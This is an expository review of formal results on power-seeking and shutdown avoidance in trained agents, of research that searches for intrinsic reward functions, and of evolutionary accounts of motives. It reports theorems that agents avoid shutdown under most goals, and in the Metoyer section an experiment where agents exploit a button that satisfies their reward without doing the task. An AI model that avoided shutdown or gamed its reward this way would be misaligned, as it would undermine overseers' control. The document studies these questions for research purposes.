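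In the two-room example, the learner has one skill for each chore, with one chore in A and two in B. If its starting distribution gives a chore probability $p$, switching to that chore alone takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. Splitting time equally between the rooms gives A's chore probability 1/2 and each of B's 1/4, so the worst switch requires 2 bits. Splitting time equally between the chores gives each probability 1/3, so every switch requires 1.58 bits. A learner preparing for the worst case should therefore spend two thirds of its time in B.

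Eysenbach and colleagues' result depends on the idealised assumption that a learner can adjust its distribution over states directly and exactly. A real learner has to adjust the parameters of its policy and collect data to find out what changed. The individual skills are also less useful than their average. Except in special cases, there are at most as many distinct skills as states, but there can be far more behaviours that are optimal for some reward. With ten states and four actions, the limits are 10 skills and 4¹⁰ (about a million) behaviours.

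Eysenbach and colleagues contrast this with meta-learning, in which a learner trains on a known distribution of tasks and has to do well on average rather than in the worst case. A learner rewarded for many specific things is in the meta-learning situation. If nine tasks in ten reward the chore in A, it should start out favouring A, and the best preparation for an unknown reward would slow it down.

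### From optimal policies to trained ones

POWER uses the value of the best possible policy, and the theorems count the reward functions for which a given behavior is optimal. Neither involves a learning algorithm, so neither can show what training will produce. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that learned policies are rarely optimal.

They illustrate the gap with a fork in which one path leads to two outcomes and the other to three. Two of those three are very hard to find, because each requires one exact action out of an astronomically large number. If the rewards are uniform, as in the two rooms, the second path has a POWER of 3/4 and the first 2/3. But for an agent that hasn't found the two hidden outcomes, the second path is worth only 1/2, so it does better to take the first. As it learns more about the environment, the second path becomes the better choice.

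*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument doesn't require optimality. In its version of Pac-Man, going left leads to death, and going right leads to either a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death has the highest utility in two of them, and a fruit does in the other four. More generally, Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one group of outcomes to another. If each setting that leads to death has $n$ rearrangements that lead to survival, with no overlap, then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

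The theorem covers a wide range of agents, including one that picks an outcome at random. That agent survives two times in three, though it has no goal and doesn't use its settings. So if a learner ends up more often in the room with more options, that alone is not evidence that it wants options or anything else. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that always chooses death, because that agent isn't retargetable.

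A learner's goal can differ from its reward, so whether training produces retargetable agents is a separate question. For the same reason, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes a conditional prediction, that learned policies will tend to seek power insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to close the gap. They assume that a trained agent has learned a goal for which everything it did in training was optimal, though that goal may differ from its training reward. In CoinRun, for example, both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" would qualify. They then place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue.

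The agent can visit the shutdown state only once, so it receives that state's reward only once. If it continues, it can reach $n$ other states that it can visit repeatedly. If shutdown is the best choice under the agent's goal, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than any of these $n$ states. Swapping its reward with one of theirs then produces a goal under which shutdown is a mistake. None of these swaps changes the rewards of states seen in training, so each new goal is as consistent with the agent's training as the original. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has $n$ counterparts that favour continuing, and the agent avoids shutdown under at least $n/(n+1)$ of the possible goals. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

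To turn this count into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal at random from all those consistent with it. They also assume that the agent values the future highly, that no reward is negative, and that it can't return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. They list these as simplifications for others to test. The random choice is probably the weakest assumption, because it treats training as having no influence on how the agent values new states. The CoinRun agents regularly went to the end of the level, which suggests that training does have an influence, because random goals would not have sent them there so often.

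### What the theorems leave open

Philosophers have mostly debated these results as evidence about whether advanced AI would seek power over people. Part of that debate also matters here, because it concerns the step from "this would be useful for most goals" to "this agent will pursue it".

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that the step often fails. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but trying to become one would probably fail and would take time Gallow would rather spend on other things. Gallow therefore asks what an agent with randomly drawn desires would choose. Such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two single acts. This is consistent with the two-room example, where the chore in A is as likely to be better than a given chore in B as it is to be worse. B has an advantage only because it contains two chores.

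Gallow accepts that advantage and illustrates it with a longer game. Each day, an agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are ten prizes and the agent knows how much it wants each of them, it will wait on the first day nine times in ten, because the first prize has only a one-in-ten chance of being its favourite. So random desires create a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later.

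But that is not a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends its choices, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same decision again. Roulette can lead to many more choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources either. An agent that wants options may gather keys when they open more rooms, but this depends on how the building is set up.

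Gallow finds two other biases. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose two rooms contain one chore each, and in a third a coin toss decides which of two other chores the robot must do. If the robot knows all the rewards, the third room beats each of the others half the time. But it is the best of the three only 29% of the time, compared with 35% for each of the others, because an average of two rewards is rarely very high. The second bias is towards keeping one's present desires, though Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require this.

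Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that power is generally useful. He counts one position as more powerful than another if an agent in it can bring about everything it could from the other, with the same probabilities, and something more. An agent with random goals is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If the added possibilities extend the old ones in every direction, almost any agent will choose the more powerful position, even at a small risk. Gallow calls such results true but uninteresting when they follow from how one defines power. Tarsney replies that the willingness to accept a risk is a substantive prediction, and that money, energy and computing power might come close to expanding an agent's options in every direction.

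Tarsney also concedes that real choices rarely look like this, because most options close off some possibilities while opening others. We can't always say which option gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals. Suppose there are three outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. Another lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent that would be happy with any outcome but one gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 4/5 from the second. An agent that cares about only one outcome gets 1/2 from the first and 3/5 from the second. Which position is "more powerful" therefore depends on whether the agents are easy or hard to please. Tarsney expects the argument to predict behaviour best when an agent has a realistic chance of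 near-total control, because such control is attractive under almost any goal.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to using counts of states to predict what agents will do. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large cluster of states that an agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. If this correctly predicts what agents will do, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. But if the prediction fails because a capable agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, then counting states is also a poor guide to whether the agent would avoid shutdown.

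The same problem can arise with the two rooms. Suppose the robot can do the chore in A with its left hand or its right. If we count these as two outcomes with independent rewards, B has the best outcome only half the time instead of two thirds. But if both hands always earn the same reward, B still has the best outcome two thirds of the time. The count depends on how we divide up the outcomes and on whether their rewards vary independently. It is hard to say what the right division is for an abstract agent with unknown goals, but when a learner is trained on a particular set of tasks, an experimenter can check which outcomes those tasks reward differently.

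Thorstad's other main objection is that reshuffled rewards may be poor evidence of what an agent could easily have valued. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values of those two outcomes would describe a robber, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad came close to becoming one, and adding more possible crimes to the list wouldn't make that any more likely. The process that formed the values matters more than the number of alternatives. Likewise, when every task rewards the chore in room A, two of the three reshufflings favour room B, but the learner never trains on either.

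## Searching for reward functions that serve a learner across environments

An outer search is a slow process, such as evolution, that selects a learner's reward function or learning rule. If the process that forms a learner's values matters more than the number of values it could have had, outer search is a sensible place to start, because researchers can run one from start to finish. It can install a drive that the learner's own experience would never build, such as curiosity in the agent that never reached the goal of the nine-room maze. If its designers had tried a thousand reward functions on a thousand such agents, some would probably have explored, found the goal and scored well. A search that kept those agents' reward functions would have kept a reward for exploring, even though it scored agents only on reaching the goal.

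### The optimal reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this kind of search into a mathematical problem, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, developed it further. They separate two things that most reinforcement learning treats as one. Fitness is what the search counts over a whole lifetime, such as the amount of food eaten. Reward is what the learner receives along the way, and the learner adapts to nothing else. The optimal reward function is the one whose learners achieve the highest fitness on average:

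$$r^*_A=\arg\max_{r_A\in\mathcal R_A}\;\mathbb E_{E\sim P(E)}\;\mathbb E_{h\sim\langle A(r_A),E\rangle}\left[F(h)\right]$$

Here $A$ is the learner, $\mathcal R_A$ is the set of candidate reward functions, and $E$ is an environment drawn from a distribution $P(E)$. The history $h$ is everything that happens to the learner in $E$ while it learns from a reward function $r_A$ in $\mathcal R_A$, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that history.

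Suppose the household robot's fitness is the number of plates it washes in its first month. One candidate reward function gives it 1 for each clean plate. A second also gives it 0.1 for each cupboard it opens. The search puts an untrained robot in each of 200 kitchens, lets it learn from the first reward function for a month, and counts the plates. Then it does the same with the second. If the second group washes more plates, perhaps because those robots find the soap sooner, the search selects the second reward function, even though opening cupboards doesn't itself add to fitness.

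The candidate reward functions always include a fitness-based one, which rises exactly when fitness does, so the optimal reward function can never do worse than the fitness-based one. Whether it does better depends on the learner and its environments.

### Water and boxes

In the 2009 experiment, a simulated animal lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The corners changed from one environment to the next but stayed fixed within a lifetime. Only eating raised fitness, but the animal couldn't eat while it was thirsty, and after a drink it became thirsty again with a probability of 0.1 per step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. It penalised thirst, which had no direct effect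 on fitness, and so did every other reward function that beat the best fitness-based one. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some reward functions made the animal drink so often that it ate too little.

The next experiment kept the grid and replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box contained food. When the animal opened it, the box stood half-open for one step, and the food escaped unless the animal ate it at once. An open box closed with probability 0.1 per step. Fitness was the number of meals. Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 reward functions that depended only on hunger and the state of the boxes. In one version, the animal lived for 10,000 steps and food was available throughout. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half.

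| Animal and boxes | Food throughout: best reward | Food throughout: best fitness-based | Food in second half: best reward | Food in second half: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
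| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The best reward function in each condition favours opening a box. When food is available throughout the animal's life, a half-open box gives a hungry animal a reward of 0.1 or 0.2. When food appears only in the second half, the reward is −0.01, still better than the −0.05 for every other hungry state. An animal with this second reward function learned where the boxes were and how to open them during the half of its life without food, so it was ready when food arrived. It also ran back and forth between the boxes, which is the better strategy in most of these environments because the trip usually takes less time than waiting for a box to close. An animal with the fitness-based reward tended to stay beside one box.

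Some of the exploring came from a small constant penalty, which can make a learner explore without any reward for novelty. The animal's value estimates start near zero. If every hungry step earns −0.01, the estimates for actions it tries soon fall below zero, so the actions it hasn't tried look better. Even the best fitness-based rewards relied on this effect.

The reward for opening boxes passes half of the test for a general drive. It kept the animal opening boxes for 10,000 steps when every box was empty and the animal could observe that there was no food. But it rewards only opening boxes, so it would not help an animal whose food was under stones. The search could not have found a broader reward, because the candidates could refer only to boxes and hunger.

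### A worm in one of three corridors

A second experiment by Singh and colleagues allowed a broader reward. A simulated bird lived on a three-by-three grid divided into three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird could see a worm only when they were on the same square. Over a life of 10,000 steps, the bird learned a model of its world from experience and used the model to plan at every step.

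The candidate rewards combined eating with a bonus for neglected actions:

$$r(s,a)=\beta_F\,\phi_F(s)+\beta_c\left(1-\frac{1}{c(s,a)}\right)$$

Here $\phi_F$ is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took action $a$ in state $s$. Before weighting, the bonus for repeating an action in the same state is 0 after one step, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. The search set only the two weights.

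| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on neglected actions | Mean worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random action) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms ate about one, far fewer than a bird that moved at random. It planned with a model that treated its current observation as the full state of the environment, even though that observation didn't record which corridors it had just searched. After the bird found a worm somewhere, the model kept predicting food there, so the bird got stuck. The best reward didn't correct the model, but it outweighed the model's faulty predictions. Taking an action that the bird had neglected for ten steps gave a reward of about 0.89, six times the reward for a worm, so the bird went round the corridors systematically and ate the worms it found.

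This bonus comes much closer to a general drive, because it doesn't depend on worms or corridors and could apply in any world with states and actions. Unlike a visit-count bonus, it also doesn't fade with experience, so the bird would keep patrolling even if somebody removed the worms for good. However, Singh and colleagues included the bonus themselves because they expected systematic exploration to help, and the search determined only how much weight to give it.

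### Why limited learners need such rewards

A fitness-based reward would be enough for a learner that could find the best policy and lived long enough to benefit from it. But the boxes animal died before it could learn everything, and the bird could not represent what it needed to know. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who had made a similar argument about what people want.

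Designers often speed up learning with "shaping" rewards, which leave the best policy unchanged. They work like better starting guesses for the value function, and their influence disappears as the learner gains experience. Singh and colleagues point out that shaping couldn't have helped the bird, because it got stuck following the policy that was best according to its own model. The bird needed a reward that changed its behaviour permanently.

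Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this explanation by varying the limits. They first let the bird see the worm from anywhere, but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan. If only worms are rewarded, a bird that plans three steps ahead and stands five steps from the worm predicts no reward from any action, so it moves at random. The bonus for neglected actions gives it a reward close enough to plan for. At zero steps the bonus made no difference, because the bird could not plan for any reward. At intermediate depths it helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning. At eight steps, enough to reach the worm from any square, the bird behaved optimally with the worm reward alone, so the bonus could not improve its behavior.

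Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited agent never gains from a reward that differs from its designer's goal. If they are right, an outer search over reward functions should gain less from giving the learner a general drive as the learner gets better at working out what its goal requires.

Other limits on the bird called for different rewards. In the "dark room" world, two neighbouring squares looked identical to the bird, so its model of how to cross them was wrong. In the "windy" world, a fan blew the bird away from the worm, but in its model the worm's position had no effect on the bird's movement. The search could now add a reward or penalty for places where the model's predictions were persistently wrong, and a bonus for actions the bird had rarely tried.

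| World | Worms per 1,000 steps: random | Reward for worms only | Best reward | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors, worm hidden | 6.0 | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark room | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Windy | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

In the corridors, the benchmark is a bird that keeps track of where it has looked. In the other two worlds, it is the best bird that avoids the difficult squares. Performance with the best reward was two thirds of the way to the benchmark in the corridors and almost all the way in the other worlds.

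In the dark room, the best reward had a weight of −0.963 on model error, 0.267 on eating and only 0.047 on rarely tried actions. The bird explored a little at first and then stayed away from places it could not predict. This reward is roughly the opposite of a curiosity bonus, which rewards prediction error. A search for useful rewards therefore doesn't always produce one that encourages curiosity. A learner that can't improve its model may do better by avoiding what it can't predict.

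The rewards transferred between the two worlds. With the reward found in the dark room, the learner collected 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps in the windy world, nearly as many as with the windy world's own reward. A version with rounded weights did well in both worlds. The two learners were identical, so the reward probably makes up for a weakness in the learner more than it fits a feature of either world. In their last test, Sorg and colleagues had an agent swing the tip of a two-link pendulum above a line. Rewarding the agent for the height of the tip helped it learn faster at almost every level of detail in its value function.

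### One measure of success, many places

Each of these experiments had one measure of success, such as meals or worms, and varied only where the food was, so none gave the learner many narrow rewards. Singh and colleagues contrast their approach with work in which the reward function differs between tasks. Their results show that an outer search can choose a broader reward using only a single, narrow criterion, provided that the environments vary and the learner is limited. They do not show that a learner would develop the same drive from its own rewards, because the drive was in the reward function from the start of the learner's life, as Singh and colleagues believe curiosity is in animals.

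They also conclude that there is no sharp line between ordinary rewards and intrinsic ones. Even eating and sex only predict reproductive success, though more closely than play does. On this view, a reward function found by search rewards various means to one end, some more direct than others, and curiosity is one of the less direct ones.

The framework assumes that someone can specify the fitness function. Bailey (2024), in *Continuously Evolving Rewards in an Open-Ended Environment*, used no stated fitness function. In Bailey's simulated ecosystem, creatures learn from a reward with several components. Each mother adjusts the weights of these components based on her own experience, then passes them on to her offspring. The population abandoned a behaviour that was rewarded at first but turned out to be harmful. The rewards can therefore adapt, but the process only adjusts the weights of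 existing components and does not replace several of them with a broader one.

### Rewards that remember

Trying every reward function on a list works only when the list is short. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) instead used genetic programming, which repeatedly combines and alters the programs that do best. Each program calculated a reward from the hunger and thirst of the animal in the world with food and water. The evolved rewards led to higher fitness than the best of the 3,240 on the original list, and they improved slightly more when the programs could also use the animal's position. Adding two or four irrelevant variables that contained random numbers slowed the search only a little.

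This is modest evidence that a search can identify the variables that matter without a designer's help, though few variables were useful and the world was tiny. In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) say that searching for a reward should help when the agent may face any of several environments, when the environment changes over time, or when the agent's lifetime is short. The gains in the boxes experiment came from the same conditions.

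Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, replaced trial and error with a gradient method, which adjusts the reward function a little at a time in whatever direction improves the result. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, took this much further. Their reward function was a recurrent neural network, a network with memory, that could take account of everything that had happened in the agent's lifetime. At the start of each lifetime a new agent began with a random policy and learned only from the network's rewards. The task's own reward served to train the network:

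$$\nabla_\eta J=\mathbb E\left[G^{\text{life}}_t\;\nabla_{\theta_t}\log\pi_{\theta_t}(a_t\mid s_t)\;\nabla_\eta\theta_t\right]$$

The reward network has parameters $\eta$, and the agent's policy $\pi$ has parameters $\theta$. The first factor is the task reward that the agent earns over the rest of its lifetime. The second is the change to the policy that would make the agent's action more likely. The third is the reward network's effect on the policy through the agent's learning. Their product is a change to the reward network that will lead future agents to learn the actions that led to lifetimes with high task reward. Tracing the third factor through thousands of updates would take too much computation, so Zheng and colleagues traced it through a limited number and used a learned estimate for the rest of the lifetime.

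Unlike the earlier experiments, these varied which things were valuable. In the first world, one square was an invisible goal whose location changed between lifetimes. Until new agents found the goal, the trained network rewarded them for visiting new places. After that, it rewarded them for returning to the goal. A hand-written bonus for rarely visited places also encouraged exploration, but it kept distracting agents after they had found the goal.

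The second world had three objects. In each lifetime, A had a random value between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. A was worth less than C on average but more in three lifetimes out of eight, so trying it early could lead to more reward over the rest of the lifetime. The network learned to send agents to A and C in the first few episodes and then back to whichever was better.

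The learned reward function penalised going to B throughout, even though the value of B was exactly as uncertain as that of C. An agent rewarded for any new information would have gone to B too. But B can never be the best object, so knowing its value could not have changed what an agent should do. The curiosity that Zheng and colleagues describe is therefore closer to an instrumental calculation that the search has built into the reward function. It stops when there is nothing useful left to learn. The bonus that kept the bird moving could not stop in this way, because it depended only on how recently the bird had acted. When Zheng and colleagues removed the network's memory and let it use only the current step, it did much worse.

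The same method also produced a reward for collecting a resource. In a third world, the three objects were boxes, and an agent needed a key, which had no value of its own, to open any of them. Agents trained on the task's reward alone never learned to open a box, while agents trained with the learned reward collected the key and behaved almost optimally. There was only one key, so the experiment can't show whether the network would have rewarded collecting spare keys.

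A learned reward can also remain useful after a change to the agent that makes a learned policy perform badly. Zheng and colleagues reversed the effects of the movement actions, added diagonal moves, and switched to a different learning algorithm, and in each case new agents still learned well from the same reward network. A policy trained across many lifetimes did better than the learned reward in the original set-up, but did badly when the actions were reversed. The reward network still worked because it had stored what to aim for, which the reversal did not change, while the policy had stored which actions to take.

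### Searching for curiosity itself

In *Meta-learning Curiosity Algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) hypothesize that curiosity evolved because exploring early in life leads to higher rewards later. They searched over short programs that calculate an intrinsic reward. Each program combined up to seven components, such as neural networks, memory buffers and distance measures, which was enough to express several published curiosity methods. After removing duplicates and programs that could not work, they had about 52,000. They used a simple predictor to choose the most promising half and tested those in a grid world, where the score was the number of different squares an agent visited.

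The best program had only five operations. It trains a network to predict the agent's latest action from the agent's current view, and gives a high reward when the network's predictions for the previous and current views differ a lot. Roughly, an agent earns reward by moving between situations in which it tends to behave differently. Thirteen of the top sixteen programs were variants of this idea, which Alet and colleagues had not seen in earlier work.

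They then tested the sixteen programs on two simulated robots, a four-legged "ant" and a one-legged "hopper". The average reward was between 67.5 and 80.0 for the ant and between 589 and 651 for the hopper. Constant or random bonuses gave −95.3 to −39.9 for the ant and 319 to 525 for the hopper. Published curiosity methods did about as well as the new programs. It is impressive that programs chosen in a small grid of images also worked on jointed robots.

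But the first stage of this search does not show that a search for reward discovers curiosity, because the score was exploration itself. The second stage is better evidence. To combine the intrinsic reward $i$ with the task reward $r$, Alet and colleagues searched over 2,500 formulas, and judged them by the task reward in a game about landing a spacecraft. When $i$ is small, the winning formula is approximately

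$$\hat r\approx i^2+\left(1-\frac tT\right)i+\frac tT\,r$$

where $t$ is the agent's age and $T$ the length of its life. An agent therefore starts out learning almost entirely from curiosity and ends up learning almost entirely from the task. A quarter of the way through its life, curiosity still has three times the weight of the task reward.

Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar order by another method. The task reward was always present, and an evolutionary search chose how much extra reward to give at each stage of training for having an effect on the world, for novelty, and for being near the goal. Novelty dominated early in both tasks. In one task, the best of four search methods raised the average score from 0.668 to 0.744. In the other, the best raised it from 0.871 to 0.902, but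 two others chose schedules under which seven in ten agents never succeeded. The search judged each schedule by training a single agent, so it may have picked schedules that scored well by luck.

### Transfer, and a shortcut

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested whether a searched reward helps with a task that played no part in the search, and whether it survives a loophole. Metoyer gave an agent four simulated needs, each of which one kind of event relieves: seeing something new, picking an object up, dropping one, and operating a door or box. Each need $h_k$ starts an episode at 0.5, rises at its own refill rate, and falls when its event occurs. The reward is the resulting drop in a weighted total:

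$$r_t=V(h_t)-V(h_{t+1}),\qquad V(h)=\sum_k w_k h_k^2$$

The search varied twelve numbers, which set the weight, degree of relief and refill rate for each need. Each candidate's score measured how well agents learned two tasks that involve fetching a key and unlocking a door. The search took 1,560 training runs, which covered 120 candidates from an evolutionary method, 120 random ones and a second round for the finalists.

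The reward selected by the evolutionary method has a positive weight on all four events, but only the need for new views refills. The weight on dropping is 0.966, and one drop takes the need for dropping from 0.5 to 0, so the first drop in an episode earns $0.966\times0.5^2\approx0.24$ and later ones earn nothing. The agent therefore earns reward for trying each kind of interaction once and for continuing to see new things.

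The held-out task had several rooms and closed doors. The agent had to find a key in a side room and open the one locked door to reach an object. Metoyer trained 20 agents with each reward and measured the average success rate over all of training, which is the "mean area" under the learning curve.

| Reward added to the task reward | Mean area | Agents that solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
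| Novelty bonus | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Best random candidate | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| Reward chosen by evolutionary search | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Hand-designed, with task-specific events | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

The searched reward transferred much better than plain novelty, but a hand-designed reward for the events that mattered in this task, picking up the key and opening the locked door, worked far better still. Metoyer suggests that the searched reward for operating a door was used up on the first door the agent tried, which might not have been the locked one. This is untested, and the hand-designed reward also differed in having needs that refill. On one of the two training tasks, where the hand-designed reward had to rely on general events like the others, it did much worse than the searched reward (0.073 against 0.349). General rewards seem to be most useful when nobody knows which specific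 ones to give. The advantage of evolutionary search over random choice is less clear than it looks in the table, because the rewards selected by the two methods did about equally well on the training tasks.

Metoyer then trained new agents on one of the original tasks and added an action, a button that set all four needs to zero without penalty. Agents got the same reward for lowering a need however they did it, so pressing the button at the start of an episode earned 0.64, the most an agent could earn from its needs in one episode. After that, picking up the key and opening the door earned nothing extra, because those needs never refill. The mean area fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 for agents with no added reward, and the number of agents that solved the task fell from 20 to 4. Near the end of training, the agents pressed the button in 7.9% of steps, less often than if they had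 picked among the seven actions at random, but most of them never learned to do much else. The search could not have rejected the reward for this weakness, because none of the environments it used to test candidates had such a button.

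## Whether evolution built specific motives or general ones

Evolution is also an outer search, but nobody gave it a list of candidate rewards to choose from. We can therefore study animals and people to see what such a search produces when rewards can depend on more than hunger and the state of two boxes. Evolution clearly gave us rewards for things other than having descendants, such as food and sex. Psychologists and neuroscientists disagree about whether it also gave us broader ones, such as a reward for finding something out.

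### Why a creature would want anything but descendants

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why evolution didn't just make us want descendants and leave us to work out how to have them. In their model, a creature finds some food and either eats it or leaves it. It survives to reproduce with probability $p$ if it eats the food and $q$ if it leaves it. The creature doesn't know either probability, but it gets a rough signal about each. It turns both signals into estimates by the same rule, because evolution can't build in knowledge of which signals to trust.

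Surviving to reproduce gives the creature a utility of 1, and failing gives 0. The act of eating gives a further utility $y$. If $\delta$ is the creature's estimate of $p-q$, it eats whenever

$$y+\delta>0$$

A creature with $y=0$ wants only descendants. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the value of $y$ with the highest chance of success satisfies

$$\mathbb E\left[\,p-q \mid \delta=-y\,\right]=0$$

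This means the creature should be undecided exactly when eating and not eating are, on average, equally good. If this is already true when $y=0$, a taste for food can't help; otherwise, the right amount of liking for food corrects the creature's mistake.

In one of their examples, $p$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the creature sees it exactly. Leaving the food always gives a chance of 1/3, but the creature's impression of that chance is a random number between 0 and 1, which it takes at face value. When such a creature is undecided, eating is in fact better by 1/6 on average, and the best taste for eating is $y=1/3$. The chances of success work out as follows:

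| Creature | Wants only descendants | Also likes eating ($y=1/3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows both chances | 55.6% | 50.0% |
| Misjudges the chance if it leaves the food | 50.0% | 52.5% |

The taste helps a creature that misjudges its situation but harms one that understands it, because the taste makes that creature eat even when the food will almost certainly kill it.

Evolution could in principle have given the creature better beliefs instead, but Samuelson and Swinkels point out that making an animal like carrots a little more is much easier than building in an understanding of vitamin A. They also show that if the creature faces many such situations with different values of $q$, any single rule for turning signals into estimates makes $y=0$ best in at most one of them.

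A reward should therefore make up for what an animal gets wrong about an action, however valuable the action is. Courtship is very useful, but an animal that likes sex and knows how to get it needs no separate liking for courtship. Similarly, in the experiments by Sorg and colleagues, the simulated bird's bonus for neglected actions became useless once the bird could plan far enough ahead to reach the worm.

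The less information an animal's judgement of an action carries, the stronger the reward for that action should be. Suppose the action's true advantage averages $a+b\delta$, where $\delta$ is the animal's estimate and a smaller $b$ means the estimate carries less information. The best reward is then $y=a/b$. If $a=0.1$, the best reward is 0.2 when $b=0.5$, but rises to 1 when $b=0.1$, as large as the reward for success itself. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why we can't decide to stop blinking for more than a few seconds.

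### How far from descendants a want should be

A creature could like carrots, food in general, or anything that gives it more choices later. The model doesn't directly determine which of these evolution should reward, but some of its assumptions are relevant.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that evolution can't attach a separate utility to every action, because what it takes to get food changes too fast. A hunter's taste for steak has to work both when the steak is on the plate and when the animal is still a day's walk away. This favours attaching utility to the meat, whose value stayed much the same for many generations, and letting the hunter work out how to get it. Samuelson and Swinkels also mention the economist Robson's related argument about creatures that have to learn which foods are useful in a new environment. These creatures have children too rarely to learn much about diet from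 that, whereas a liking for certain nutrients gives them feedback at every meal.

However, evolution should build in very specific wants, such as a fear of snakes, where experience would teach the lesson too late. Samuelson and Swinkels illustrate this by comparing snakes with mushrooms. Suppose that each trip through a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of a fatal bite and otherwise gives no sign of danger, while a poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 of the people who eat it and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is more dangerous each time, but nearly everyone who eats one survives and learns to stop. Someone who keeps crossing the swamp gets no such warning, and has a 63% chance of dying there within a thousand trips. This may be why a fear of snakes is common and a fear of mushrooms is rare.

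Evolution could favor either a liking or a dislike for exploring. An animal can't know what is in the next valley before it looks, so if it tends to underrate what it would find, a liking for new places would help it. But if it overrates the unknown when it is undecided, it should dislike them. Samuelson and Swinkels give an example of a creature that is right on average about both of its choices and still does best with a negative $y$. The argument predicts rewards for intermediate things, but we need evidence from animals and people to know how general those things are.

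### The case for specific motives

Tooby and Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that no general motive could replace many specific ones. An animal can't observe its own fitness, which takes generations to show, so it has to learn from some observable sign of success. But success differs from one domain to another, and they hold that no single sign tracks fitness in all of them. For example, sex with a healthy stranger may raise an animal's fitness, while sex with a sibling tends to lower it by harming the offspring. An animal is unlikely to discover this by trial and error, so it needs a specific aversion to sex with siblings.

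A general drive would sometimes fail in this way. A parent that wanted only to keep its options open wouldn't give its single portion of food to its child, because it has more options while it holds the food. A forager that wanted only information would try an unfamiliar mushroom that might be poisonous.

*Renovating the Pyramid of Needs* (Kenrick and colleagues, 2010) lists seven fundamental motives: immediate physiological needs, self-protection, affiliation, status, finding a mate, keeping a mate, and parenting. The list revises Maslow's pyramid, which has self-actualisation at the top. Kenrick and colleagues removed self-actualisation as a separate motive because, they argued, creative and intellectual pursuits probably owe much to status and mating. The list does not include curiosity as a separate motive either.

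But some of the listed motives are fairly general. High status can bring food, allies, protection and mates, and belonging to a group can bring most of the same things. The list divides motives by the problems our ancestors had to solve, and some of those problems were about getting something useful for many purposes.

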